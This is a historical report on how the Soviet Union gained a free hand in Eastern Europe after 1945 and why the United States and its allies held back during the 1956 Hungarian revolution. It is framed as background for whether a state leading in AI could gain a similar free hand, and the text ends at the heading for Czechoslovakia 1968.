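# Why the West stood aside in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and whether an AI leader could gain the same free hand

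## How Europe was divided after 1945 and what a tacit concession is

In November 1956 the Soviet army crushed a revolution in Hungary. In August 1968 it led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, where the ruling communists had begun to loosen censorship and party control. Both countries belonged to the Soviet bloc, the communist states of Eastern Europe under Soviet military and political control, and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies condemned both interventions but did not use force to resist them. The Soviet Union therefore had a free hand, meaning it could use force against these countries without expecting armed resistance from other great powers. How it gained that free hand bears on whether an AI leader (a state whose AI capabilities are well ahead of every rival's) could coerce non-nuclear countries while its nuclear-armed rivals stood aside.

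Moscow's freedom to act came from where the armies stood in 1945 and from how each victor later responded when the other used its position, rather than from any treaty.

### Where the armies stopped

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and over the next four years the Red Army drove the Germans back across Eastern Europe. Lonnie Johnson, in the chapter *Spheres of Influence II* of his history of Central Europe, estimates that 13 million members of the Soviet armed forces and 7 million Soviet civilians died. He writes that Stalin was intent on controlling territory beyond the Soviet frontiers for the sake of security. By the beginning of 1945 Soviet troops had occupied almost all of Poland and overrun Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, while American and British troops held France and much of Italy and had entered Germany.

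Western leaders had adjusted to this early. Roosevelt and Churchill promised self-government to peoples who had lost it by force in the Atlantic Charter of 1941. But at the Tehran conference two years later, by Johnson's account, they left Stalin more or less free to run whatever territory his armies took.

Churchill went further in October 1944. He met Stalin in the Kremlin on the night of the 9th, proposed that they settle their affairs in the Balkans, and wrote on a piece of paper how much influence each side should have in each country. The International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of Churchill, Stalin, and the "Naughty Document"* (2024) reprints the passage from his memoirs. The Soviet share was to be 90 per cent in Romania, 75 in Bulgaria, 50 in Hungary, 50 in Yugoslavia and 10 in Greece. Stalin ticked the paper. Churchill suggested burning it, but Stalin told him to keep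 it.

The British minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), contain no percentages. Churchill asks for "the first say" in Greece, as Stalin would have it in Romania, and advises against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. The next day the foreign ministers, Eden and Molotov, haggled over the percentages. *Churchill returns to Moscow* treats their haggling as proof of how vague the figures were. Johnson gives the revised Soviet shares as 80 per cent in Bulgaria and 75 in Hungary, and notes that nobody discussed how to measure a percentage of influence.

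The importance of this note is easy to overstate. Churchill maintained, as one would expect, that he had dealt only with wartime arrangements, but the note also matches the outcome rather poorly. Hungary started at fifty-fifty and ended wholly under Soviet control, as did Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were not on the list. Yugoslavia, also fifty-fifty, came under its own communists and broke with Moscow in 1948.

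The position of the armies predicts the outcome better. Paul Keal, whose *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* is one of the few full studies of the subject, starts from military occupation. Hast (2012), in *Beyond the Pejorative*, summarises his account: the Western powers stayed out of Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, where the Soviets were, and the Soviets stayed out of Italy and Greece. Molotov (1945) reasoned the same way in a private note from early January 1945, *Working Notes of V.M. Molotov on the 'Zones of Action'*. He remarked that the Western allies had not consulted Moscow about the governments of Belgium, France or Greece, and wrote, "We did not interfere, because it is the zone of action" of their troops. He was writing about Poland, where he evidently expected the Western allies not to interfere either.

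### What Yalta promised

A month later the three leaders met at Yalta, in the Crimea. In the Declaration on Liberated Europe, part of the signed *Protocol of Proceedings at the Yalta Conference* (1945, from the archive CVCE), the three governments undertook to help the liberated peoples form broadly representative interim governments, which would hold free elections as early as possible. For Poland, they agreed to add democratic leaders from inside the country and from exile to the Soviet-sponsored provisional government, which would then hold "free and unfettered elections". The protocol contains no transfer of 100 million people to Soviet control, but many East European dissidents later used "Yalta" as a word for betrayal because they believed the West had handed those people over there.

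The declaration's weakness was enforcement. Roosevelt's draft of 9 February, in the Office of the Historian's *Text Proposed by the United States for a Declaration on Liberated Europe* (1945), would have bound the three governments to "immediately establish appropriate machinery" for their joint responsibilities. The version they signed bound them only to "immediately consult together", and only when the three governments thought conditions made action necessary. A government that was itself at fault could therefore avoid consultation by holding that nothing was wrong.

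In the same protocol they settled how the future United Nations Security Council would vote. Every decision of substance needed the concurring votes of the permanent members, including the Soviet Union. A permanent member that was party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but could veto enforcement. The West thus left Yalta with a promise of free elections but no agreed means of holding Stalin to it, and he could veto any attempt to enforce it through the Security Council.

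### Two alliances and the countries between them

American policy hardened in 1947. In March President Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist Soviet pressure, and he declared the Truman Doctrine, a general policy of supporting countries in that position. In June the United States proposed the Marshall Plan, a program of aid to rebuild Europe's economies. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to take part, but the Soviet Union stopped them. Communists seized full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviets closed the land routes to West Berlin, the Western-held part of a city deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers supplied West Berlin by air for eleven months before the Soviets reopened the routes in May 1949.

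In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Each member agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and to assist with whatever action it considered necessary. West Germany joined in May 1955. Within days the Soviet Union set up the Warsaw Pact with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. The same month, the occupying powers in Austria signed a treaty to end their occupation. Austria then declared itself neutral, which more or less completed the Cold War division of Europe.

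On paper the Warsaw Pact was also a defensive alliance against outside attack, but it offered its smaller members no protection against the Soviet Union. Britain and France had guaranteed Poland in 1939 and gone to war when Germany invaded it. After 1945 no Western government gave any country in the Soviet bloc such a guarantee. NATO's members had promised to defend one another, but they owed Hungary and Czechoslovakia only the general obligations of the United Nations Charter and, in the American and British case, whatever remained of their commitments at Yalta.

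### How a power concedes without agreeing

A sphere of influence is a region in which one great power claims the final say over weaker states and other great powers in practice allow it. The China Story's *Meridians of Influence in a Nervous World* quotes Keal's definition, in which a single outside power has predominant influence in the region and limits the freedom of action of the states within it. That definition focuses on relations inside the region, but the conduct of the other great powers matters equally, because a claim that rivals contest by force does not establish a sphere of influence.

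Governments have sometimes drawn spheres of influence in writing, as Hitler and Stalin did in the secret protocol to their 1939 pact. The Soviet sphere after the war rested mostly on a tacit concession. A state makes a tacit concession when it leaves a rival's control unopposed, through its conduct rather than by agreement, and both sides come to rely on this. Keal calls the result a tacit understanding and says it arises from "unilateral acts or the conspicuous absence of certain acts", together with the other side's response or failure to respond (quoted in Hast).

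In a tacit concession, one power acts, its rival only protests, and the first power concludes that it can go further, as happened in Eastern Europe from 1944 to 1948. Soviet officials and their local clients imprisoned or executed non-communist politicians across the region. Kanet (1990), in *Superpower Cooperation in Eastern Europe*, finds that the United States made only minimal efforts beyond diplomatic complaints. In Romania in 1944–45, Washington would not even let its representatives meet local politicians, in case this led to conflict with the Soviets. In Kanet's view, Stalin had no settled plan for Eastern Europe at the end of the war, and pushed harder as he sensed that the Americans and British could not or would not oppose him effectively.

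Finally, the rival has to make clear where its tolerance ends. Truman did this in his speech of March 1947, when he offered help to countries still outside Soviet control and committed himself to nothing on behalf of those inside. Keal reads the speech as American resignation to the Soviet sphere as much as resistance to its growth. The Soviet Union tested the limit with the Berlin blockade, and the West held to it. From then on, each government could plan around the other's restraint, and every crisis in which both behaved as expected gave them more reason to expect the same next time.

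The economist Thomas Schelling took up the question of why such a line settles in one place rather than another in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), where he studied bargaining between parties who cannot talk or would not trust what they heard. He gave an informal sample of people a map with a river on it and told them to imagine two opposing commanders, who each wanted as much ground as possible but wanted above all to avoid a clash. Without communicating, each commander had to order his troops to a line. If the lines overlapped or left an appreciable gap, there would be fighting. Well over half of the respondents drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have kept the peace.

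The river was the one place that each player could expect the other to expect, although it was not fair and nobody had proposed it. Schelling called such a place a focal point, and he found that people accept one even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In another game, three players, A, B and C, each wrote down the three letters in some order. If the lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. If they differed, nobody got anything. Of the 16 people who played C, 14 wrote ABC and so put themselves last.

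Schelling thought the same logic explains where a retreat stops. Troops who have fallen back to a river can be expected to make a stand there, because if they retreat further there is no obvious next place to stop. In Europe, the limit of military occupation served the same purpose as the river. Both sides could see it and had troops on it, and a government that crossed it would have had trouble persuading the other that it meant to stop a little further on.

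The analogy has limits. His subjects played for small and mostly imaginary sums, and everyone with a stake in the outcome took part. Hungarians and Czechs had no part in the tacit bargaining between Washington and Moscow, although they suffered most of the harm from it. A focal point also explains where a line runs if both sides would rather yield than fight, but it doesn't explain why they would rather yield.

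Keal's account has a different weakness, its evidence. An unspoken understanding can be seen only in conduct, and a government that holds back out of fear acts the same way as one that holds back because it accepts a rule. In *Spheres of influence in international politics*, the thesis in which he first developed the argument, Keal infers an understanding because both superpowers behaved as though they recognised each other's sphere, although both denied it. His article *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983) explains the denials. Washington could not reconcile spheres with the equal sovereignty of states, and Moscow could not admit to acting as a great power when it claimed to act for socialism. The denials are therefore weak evidence against an understanding, but inaction alone is also weak evidence for one. To tell fear from acceptance, one needs to know what officials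 told each other when they made the decision.

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international order whom Hast also discusses, put the claim more cautiously, writing that the superpowers behaved "as if in conformity with a rule" that they had not agreed on or even fully understood. Bull denied that either gave the other a free hand, since each kept up an interest in the other's sphere and contacts within it. He used "free hand" more broadly than this report does. Western governments gave up armed resistance, but they continued to broadcast to Eastern Europe, trade with it and encourage its governments to differ from Moscow.

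### Approving, recognising and declining to fight

People who say that the West "accepted" Soviet control may mean that it approved of that control, recognised it in law, or declined to fight it. A government can decline to fight without approving or giving legal recognition.

American governments neither approved of Soviet control of Eastern Europe nor recognised it in law. Kanet describes a consistent American aim of encouraging diversity and autonomy within the bloc, and the Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, went as far as declaring a policy of "liberation", meaning freeing Eastern Europe from Soviet rule. The clearest case of non-recognition is that of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the annexation, but never tried to reverse it by force. Hungary and Czechoslovakia were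 legally independent states with their own seats at the United Nations, so a Soviet invasion of either was a straightforward violation of sovereignty, and Western diplomats could say so without contradicting their own position.

The West made the concession entirely through its armies' inaction, so people under Soviet control could easily misread it. Someone in Budapest who heard Western disapproval might reasonably expect help, even though the West's conduct gave observers in Moscow no reason to expect it.

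### Why a promise to fight is hard to extend

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's threat to fight for another country in order to prevent an attack on it. NATO depended on it, because the United States was promising to risk its own cities for those of Western Europe. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes a threat to defend the homeland, which is credible even if nobody states it, from a threat to defend somewhere abroad, which generally has to be made credible. He remarks in the book that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops could be counted on to defend France. They doubted this even though France had a treaty with the United States.

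The difficulty grows once the opponent has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Striking first can then achieve at most damage limitation, which reduces the harm a rival's nuclear forces could do but does not prevent all of it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In 1956 it could devastate Western Europe but could reach the United States with relatively little; by 1968 nobody seriously doubted that it could retaliate against American cities. In both years, a government considering fighting for a country in the Soviet bloc had to weigh its critical risk, the highest probability of general war it would accept rather than yield.

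A state can push a rival past that threshold without being the stronger side. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that the West held back in Hungary because Moscow had enough strength, and seemed ready enough to use it, that Hungary did not look worth the danger of a war. In his account, this decision did not depend on the West believing that the Soviet Union was stronger or that the West would suffer more in a war.

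## Hungary 1956: why the United States and its allies held back

Dwight Eisenhower campaigned for president in 1952 against containment of the Soviet Union, promising "rollback" and "liberation" for Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times, *Hungary's 50-year grudge*). Hungarians took up arms in Budapest on 23 October 1956, and the Soviet troops already in the country failed to stop the fighting. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister and began to dismantle one-party rule. On 31 October the Soviet leaders decided to crush the revolution, and on 4 November their army attacked Budapest. Eisenhower's administration never came close to fighting for Hungary, having ruled this out in secret papers nearly three years earlier.

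### Liberation in public and in private

In December 1953 the National Security Council, where the president settled foreign and military policy with his senior officials, adopted NSC 174, *United States Policy Toward The Soviet Satellites In Eastern Europe* (1953). The paper stated that no major satellite could leave the Soviet bloc "except by Soviet acquiescence or by war". It called for opposing Soviet domination by means short of military force. Under this policy, the United States would encourage resistance, but without "incitement to premature revolt" and without committing itself on when or how it would help.

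Harold Stassen, who then ran the foreign aid agency, asked at the council's meeting of 23 December 1953 whether anyone had planned for a revolt that succeeded. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and C. D. Jackson, an adviser to the president, both told him that they were making such plans, but nobody produced any in 1956.

The council revised the policy in July 1956, after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, had unsettled the bloc by denouncing Stalin. In the new draft, NSC 5608 (1956), the planners saw more room for American influence. They still thought that Soviet domination "remains firm", and they knew of no underground group that could keep up organised resistance. In a draft annex they wrote of "encouraging evolutionary change". They wanted Radio Free Europe, the American-run station that broadcast to the bloc from Munich, to keep the hope of freedom alive without inciting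 revolt. Eisenhower approved the paper on 18 July, with minor changes, as NSC 5608/1.

The administration had a policy of liberation but did not expect it to succeed soon. James Conant, the American High Commissioner in Germany, said in 1953 that the aim in East Germany was to keep the pot simmering without bringing it to the boil. Ronald Landa, in *Almost Successful Recipe* (2012), applies the remark to all of Eastern Europe.

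Officials had reasons not to say this openly. Guidance from 1955 on negotiating with Moscow, reprinted in a State Department *Editorial Note*, forbade any action that "even appears to indicate any abandonment" of the satellites' independence. Another reason was to win votes. Charles Gati, a political scientist who fled Hungary after the revolution, argues in *Come Clean in Hungary* (2006) that Eisenhower aimed his promises at Americans of East European descent in states such as Ohio. Historians who are less angry about it also see a very large gap between words and intentions. Günter Bischof, in *The Collapse of Liberation Rhetoric* (2006), calls it a "gaping gulf".

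### A reassurance without an offer

*The 1956 Hungarian Revolution* (2012), Landa's draft study for the Defense Department's historical office, begins its account of that autumn's decisions with Poland. On 19 October Khrushchev flew to Warsaw to confront the new Polish communist leader, Władysław Gomułka, and backed down. Two days later a television interviewer reminded John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State and Allen's brother, that the United States had not responded when East Germans rose in 1953, and asked whether it would sit back again. Dulles said he did not think American forces would go into Poland or East Germany. Sending them "would precipitate a full scale world war", he said, and would probably wipe out the people trying to win their independence. He added that the Soviet Union perhaps had a technical right under the Warsaw Pact to move troops into Poland.

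By the time the National Security Council met on 26 October, there was fighting in Budapest. Hungary was not on the agenda, but Allen Dulles raised it in his briefing. Eisenhower worried most that the Soviet leaders, seeing their position in the satellites collapse, might do something desperate and even start a global war. He recalled that Hitler had fought on in the face of certain defeat and had pulled Europe down with him. Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, suggested telling Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that the West would not exploit freedom in the satellites to threaten the Soviet Union. Eisenhower declined because he doubted that the Soviet leaders really feared a Western attack.

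These two views are compatible. A government can be ready to fight over the loss of an empire even if nobody threatens its own territory. But a promise not to attack does little for such a government, which needs to hear something that makes the loss easier to bear.

Stassen came round to roughly this idea the same afternoon. He wrote to Eisenhower that Moscow might expect Hungary, once lost, to join NATO, and that Washington should therefore make clear it would accept Hungary "on the Austrian basis", independent and outside the Western alliance. He also put the idea to Foster Dulles in person, but Dulles feared that the Russians would publicise a private approach and that the Hungarian rebels would conclude the Americans were dealing with Moscow behind their backs. Dulles was also unsure whether to commit these countries to neutrality.

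Dulles used only part of the idea. He added a passage, which Eisenhower approved, to the speech he was due to give in Dallas the next day. According to the State Department's printed text, *Address by the Secretary of State Before the Dallas Council* (1956), he said that the United States had no ulterior purpose in wanting the satellites to be independent, and added, "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies." Dulles left out Stassen's two concrete points, neutrality for Hungary and a bar on its joining NATO. Without them, he had described an American attitude, which could change, and had offered nothing that the Soviet leaders could accept or bargain over. He also surrounded the passage with harsh language, praising the Hungarians who were defying "the murderous fire of Red Army tanks" and comparing imperialist dictatorships to whited sepulchres.

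Soviet diplomats knew about the speech before any American passed it on to them. On 28 October Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative at the UN Security Council, cited it there as a call to replace the Hungarian government. The next day Dulles cabled the passage to Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador in Moscow, and asked him to bring it to the attention of the Soviet leaders, including Zhukov.

Bohlen was not hopeful. Zhukov had sought him out at a reception on 29 October, and Bohlen reported the conversation in a telegram to the State Department the next day. Zhukov told him that the Warsaw Pact existed to protect socialist governments from any threat, and that Soviet forces could have crushed the opposition in Poland "like flies". Bohlen thought much of what he heard was untrue. At another reception on the evening of 30 October, he took aside Zhukov and Molotov, who was no longer foreign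 minister, and translated Dulles's words from memory. He avoided Khrushchev and Premier Bulganin because journalists were watching. Molotov said he would look up the speech. Zhukov found Dulles's words hard to reconcile with the president's encouragement of the rebels.

The next morning the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, decided to invade. Some scholars have concluded from the timing that Bohlen gave Moscow a green light. Landa doubts this because nobody mentions the message, the speech or the Security Council in the surviving notes of the meeting, though the notes are too fragmentary to prove the point. Soviet leaders also had better evidence of American intentions. Dulles had said on television that he did not expect to send troops into the bloc, and on 28 October Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, ruled out military involvement on the same programme.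 American forces in Europe went on alert but made no visible movements. The two cabinet members' public statements before the invasion went further than a tacit concession.

On 27 October, Alberico Casardi, NATO's assistant secretary general for political affairs, advised member governments not to say that they would never intervene, because Soviet hardliners could then claim "carte blanche" for repression. NATO issued no public statement on Hungary until mid-December.

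In a telegram to the Moscow embassy that November, after the invasion, the State Department conceded that the Soviets were "unlikely to be impressed with our professed lack of military interest", since a Soviet withdrawal would bring the United States real political advantages. A withdrawal would have brought the same advantages when Dulles gave his reassurance in Dallas.

### The options that officials considered

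Officials ruled out sending troops almost at once. Eisenhower later explained that Western forces had no easy way in, because Hungary bordered only communist countries and neutral Austria. The larger objection was the risk of war. Richard Davis, of the State Department's planning staff, wrote on 28 October that any American intervention would cause a major crisis with the Soviet Union and possibly general war. Dulles approved his recommendations the next day. After the invasion, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told colleagues that they could not help "unless we are willing to risk a full scale atomic war". The American, British and French representatives at NATO also quickly ruled out force, and Landa found no evidence that the alliance ever considered it.

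Fear of war explains why Washington refused to send troops better than it explains why it refused to take lesser steps. On 30 October the American intelligence agencies estimated that only open military intervention, or obvious preparation for it, was likely to make Moscow deliberately run a greater risk of general war. They believed the Soviet leaders knew that a nuclear exchange would do them unacceptable damage. The agencies worried more about an accidental war, which they expected to start in East Germany if it started at all. By their estimate, Washington had some options between making speeches and sending an army.

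Insurgents came to the American legation in Budapest several times to ask for anti-tank guns, and said they did not need American soldiers. An official who remembered these visits also knew that Soviet-made weapons captured in Korea were stored in West Germany. Some CIA officers favoured more direct involvement, but staff of the National Security Council's Planning Board discussed and rejected both covert help for the rebels and a redeployment of American forces to warn Moscow. In a message that arrived on 2 November, the military attaché in Budapest asked the Pentagon what to say if the Hungarian government requested arms. Jacob Beam of the State Department believed that any reply could be misinterpreted, so officials sent none.

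A decision to help would also have been hard to carry out. Gati had access to the CIA's operational files and was stunned to find that the agency had only one official operating in Hungary in 1956. It had no Hungarian-speaking agent across the border in Austria.

Robert Amory, a CIA official who sat on the Planning Board, wanted to go much further. As Soviet reinforcements poured into Hungary, he recommended an ultimatum. If Moscow ignored it, he wanted nuclear strikes on the city of Lvov and on selected mountain passes to cut the roads and railways into Hungary. He thought the United States had a nuclear advantage it would never have again. Allen Dulles told him to take the idea to Robert Bowie, the head of the State Department's planning staff, and it apparently went no further. Thirty years later Amory conceded that the proposal must look like lunacy.

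Several officials wanted to negotiate a neutral status for Hungary, but the proposal never reached Moscow. Davis had listed it as something to consider. Stassen wrote it into the Planning Board's draft paper of 31 October, and added that Washington might consult its allies about withdrawing some American troops from Western Europe if Soviet troops left Hungary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Moscow would then press for all American forces to leave. Dulles had already assured Moscow, in Dallas, that the United States did not want Hungary as an ally. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep that possibility open and opposed the assurance, because it might weaken American influence on the new Hungarian government and "could in the future operate to our military disadvantage". In Vienna, a group of American diplomats suggested trading American forces in Italy for Soviet forces in Hungary. Their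 ambassador did not object but apparently never sent the idea on.

On 1 November Nagy unilaterally took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact and declared it neutral. The State Department did not know how to respond. It had instructed its new minister to Hungary, Edward Wailes, not to present his credentials to Nagy's government. It changed its mind on 3 November, too late for him to present them before the Soviet attack.

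In the last days of October, Washington held back as much from optimism as from fear. On 30 October the Soviet government drafted a conciliatory declaration on its relations with the satellites, offering to discuss the presence of its troops, and published it the next day. Foster Dulles told Vice President Nixon that they were watching the beginning of the collapse of the Soviet empire. On 26 October Eisenhower had turned down Stassen's request for a special meeting on Hungary, deferring the subject to the National Security Council's next regular session on 1 November. That morning Dulles suggested dropping it, saying the situation had largely taken care of itself, and Eisenhower agreed. In the afternoon the White House learned that Nagy was protesting the arrival of new Soviet troops.

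These papers also bear on whether American officials held back out of fear or because they accepted a rule. In private they talked mostly about war, but Davis wanted to tell Moscow that the United States recognised "legitimate Soviet security interests" in the region, and Quarles thought the Soviet Union could not tolerate a satellite government that was non-communist or outside the Warsaw Pact. Neither man approved of Soviet rule, but both treated Moscow's claim on Hungary as a constraint on American policy. The tacit understanding that Keal describes therefore has some support in what officials said privately as well as in what they did.

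### Suez and the Security Council

Foster Dulles's first practical step was to take the Hungarian crisis to the United Nations. On 25 October he worried that people would say the administration had been "caught napping". Eisenhower did not want to act without allies, or to look as if he was courting voters two weeks before an election.

France objected to any commission of inquiry because it might set an awkward precedent for its war in Algeria, and Britain had the same concern about Cyprus. The Foreign Office also argued that a debate in the Security Council would encourage the Hungarians to "needless self-slaughter" and make the Soviets harsher. Dulles persuaded the British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, and the three governments wrote to the Council on 27 October. The record of the Council's *754th Meeting* (1956) lists their letter. The next day, the Council voted by nine to one, with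 Yugoslavia abstaining, to put Hungary on its agenda.

On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt under a plan secretly agreed with Britain and France, which wanted to undo Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal. On 30 October the British and French threatened to send their own forces. Eisenhower and Dulles condemned the attack. Dulles told the National Security Council on 1 November that it was "nothing less than tragic" to face this choice just as the West was about to win a victory over Soviet colonialism in Eastern Europe. He argued that if the United States did not lead the opposition to the attack, the newly independent countries of Asia and Africa would turn to Moscow. Britain and France vetoed the UN Security Council's resolution on Egypt, so the question went to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Security Council postponed its next meeting on Hungary.

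The Western powers then exchanged positions. Britain and France now wanted a quick vote on Hungary and a Soviet veto, which would send the question to the Assembly, where Egypt was already under discussion. The Americans suspected that the two governments wanted to distract the Assembly from Egypt, and tried to prevent the transfer. Dulles called it a mockery for them to come in "with bombs falling over Egypt" and denounce the Soviet Union. On 3 November the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, introduced a resolution on Hungary but did not seek a vote on it. The Hungarian representative had just reported that Soviet and Hungarian officers were discussing a withdrawal. Lodge then cast the deciding vote against a motion to meet the next day, and the Council adjourned until Monday the 5th. That night KGB officers arrested the Hungarian negotiators, and at about four in the morning Soviet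 forces attacked Budapest.

The Security Council met within hours, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling for its troops to withdraw. The General Assembly then called for UN observers to go to Hungary. János Kádár's new government, which Moscow had installed, refused on 12 November to let them in. Eisenhower and his advisers had already decided against a UN armed force when they met at the White House on 4 November.

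Lodge's vote probably changed nothing, though it looks bad and drew much criticism. The Soviet leaders had decided three days earlier to invade, and a quicker vote would only have brought their veto sooner.

The wider effect of Suez is harder to judge. The West would not have sent an army even without it. Gati maintains that the United States had no means of helping Hungary with or without Suez, and Landa's evidence supports him on the use of force. But Suez drew Washington's attention away from Hungary just as Moscow was turning from conciliation to force, and it divided the Western powers at the UN. It may also have influenced the Soviet decision. On 28 October, according to the *Working Notes* of the Presidium's session (1956), Khrushchev wanted a ceasefire to avoid the kind of trouble Britain and France had in Egypt. Three days later he argued that if Moscow gave way, the West would gain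 Hungary as well as Egypt.

### What Hungarians expected

After the revolution a New York firm interviewed Hungarian refugees in Austria, and Landa reproduces some of the results. The interviewers showed 1,107 people a card listing possible reasons Hungarians had been willing to attempt an uprising and asked which had mattered most. Forty per cent chose the example of Poland, 18 per cent the rehabilitation of the purged communist leader Rajk and other victims, and 12 per cent the Soviet leaders' denunciation of Stalin. Encouragement from the West came fourth, with 11 per cent.

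Far more people counted on the West once the fighting began. Asked another question, 965 of the refugees said that Hungarians had expected Western aid. When asked why, 21 per cent of these said that the West was the only possible source of help, 19 per cent mentioned Western broadcasts in general, 10 per cent Western propaganda and 7 per cent Radio Free Europe by name. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because these people had fled and were speaking after the West had failed to come. Still, the answers suggest that Western broadcasts and propaganda did more to raise hopes during the revolution than to start it.

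Landa puts more of the blame on the United Nations. Hungarians followed its debates closely by radio. On 3 November Budapest radio announced that a plane with 16 UN delegates was on its way, though the UN had not discussed sending any. The next day the General Assembly voted to send an emergency force to Egypt, and rumours spread in Budapest that UN troops were coming there too. An American businessman sheltering in an apartment building wrote in his diary that Hungarian soldiers asked him when the troops would arrive.

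Only 5 per cent of the refugees cited confidence in the UN as a reason for expecting help. Landa thinks the figure is misleading, because the interviewers had to sort free answers into overlapping categories and because nobody had much faith in the UN by then. He may be right, but he relies on diaries and recollections, and the interviews provide the only numbers available. The confusion over the force for Egypt also came too late to explain people's hopes in October.

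The longest-running dispute is over Radio Free Europe. Gati accuses the station of encouraging the insurgents to go all the way and of broadcasting instructions for making Molotov cocktails. In *Failed Illusions*, his book on the revolution, he adds that it backed demands that could not succeed while opposing Nagy, the one leader who might have reached a compromise. *Looking Back at the Cold War*, a 2016 Wilson Center article, argues that the broadcasts were cautious and that nobody called for insurrection.

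Landa takes a position between them. A few of Radio Free Europe's Hungarian-language programmes did explain how to make Molotov cocktails, and some vilified Nagy before 30 October, against instructions. But an examination of 500 scripts found only one programme that implied Western military intervention. It summarised a story in the London *Observer*, whose correspondent had heard from a high American official that the National Security Council had discussed using atomic weapons on Soviet supply lines. An editor at the station added that Western capitals expected a practical sign of sympathy "at any hour". Landa thinks the official was probably Amory. If so, the station's most misleading broadcast originated in a proposal that an American official had made but his superiors had not taken up.

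The station's instructions were more careful than some of its programmes. CIA guidance of 25 October, summarised alongside the National Security Council's discussion of July 1956, called for caution in judging Nagy. In December, CIA officials noted that the station's parent committee in New York had not passed some of the agency's guidance on to Munich. This helps explain how Gati and his opponents can both cite evidence.

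Counting scripts may also miss how people understood what they heard. In an interview quoted by Thomas Torda, Géza Jeszenszky, who was 15 in 1956 and later became Hungary's ambassador in Washington, said the radio had encouraged resistance but had not instigated the revolution. He thought that if anything misled Hungarians, it was the administration's own talk of liberation and rollback. *Liberation Cancelled!*, in the *Hungarian Review*, says Eisenhower's 1952 promise "sounded a war cry" in the region. Someone who had lived with that promise for four years could expect an army to come even if no broadcaster said so.

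### What diplomacy might have achieved

Gati accuses Washington of hypocrisy. He told NPR in 2006 that when the revolt came, the State Department's planners did not have "a single plan on the shelf". He accepts that military help would have risked war, but thinks Washington had other options. It could have urged the Hungarians to slow down and settle for limited gains, gone to the UN before the Soviet crackdown, and offered to withdraw American forces from a small Western European country in exchange for a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary. He relies on the Soviet Presidium's vote of 30 October not to use force, which it reversed the next day. In an interview published by the History News Network (2006), he suggested that Moscow might have tolerated a semi-independent Hungary, with limited pluralism and some small private shops, while hoping to take back the concessions later.

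László Borhi, a Hungarian historian, is as critical of American motives as Gati but gives less reason to think that anything would have worked. In *Hungary in the Cold War 1945-1956* he concludes that both powers practised power politics, the Soviets openly and the Americans subtly, with little regard for what happened to Hungarians. He also argues that the United States had no leverage over the Soviets, who had given up cooperation with the West for the sake of a closed sphere in Eastern Europe. If he is right about leverage, the United States missed less of an opportunity than Gati believes.

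Landa tries to soften the usual verdict on the administration. He shows that it expected unrest in Poland and Hungary and took the lead at the UN until the Suez crisis interrupted this effort. The record contradicts Gati on the UN, since the Security Council took up Hungary a week before the invasion. But Gati is right, and Landa agrees, that nobody in Washington had prepared for a revolt that lasted.

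Gati also claims, in the interview, that the dominant view in the White House was that gradual change in Hungary would not serve American interests. His best evidence is Nixon's remark to the National Security Council in July 1956 that a return of the Soviet iron fist "wouldn't be an unmixed evil" for the United States. But Nixon's cynicism is hard to find in the government's decisions. The council's papers recommended gradual change, and in October Dulles approved a paper whose immediate aim in Hungary was to prevent further Soviet intervention.

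The two men agree more about the missed chance than their tone suggests. Landa finds Bohlen's approach of 30 October "feeble" and thinks Eisenhower neglected the matter. He writes that the outcome might have been different if the council had agreed on an attractive proposal by 28 or 29 October. He still ends by praising Eisenhower and Dulles for a patience that "earned its reward" when communism eventually collapsed.

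There was a case for a deal in those few days. Soviet troops had left Austria a year earlier, and on 31 October Khrushchev seems to have worried about losing Hungary to the West straight after Egypt, a blow to Soviet prestige that a matching American withdrawal would have eased. But the obstacles were greater. As *Looking Back at the Cold War* points out, Austria had never had a communist government to lose, and what alarmed Khrushchev was the end of party rule in Hungary, which no bargain over troops would have reversed. An arrangement that left reforming communists in charge, as in Poland, stood a better chance, but by the end of October the crowds in Budapest had pushed Nagy to go well beyond that. Washington would have had to learn all this while mostly cut off from its legation, and then persuade its allies and the Joint Chiefs within about four days.

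On 26 October, five days before the Presidium made up its mind, Stassen asked for an offer to Moscow of neutrality for Hungary. Moscow would probably have refused, but the offer would have had little downside, since Eisenhower's own intelligence agencies estimated that it carried almost no risk of a deliberate Soviet move towards war. In its November telegram, when the Soviet army already controlled Hungary, the State Department suggested that a neutral country such as Sweden or Switzerland might appeal for a Soviet withdrawal, perhaps in connection with Hungarian neutrality.

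## Czechoslovakia 1968: the invasion and the Western response

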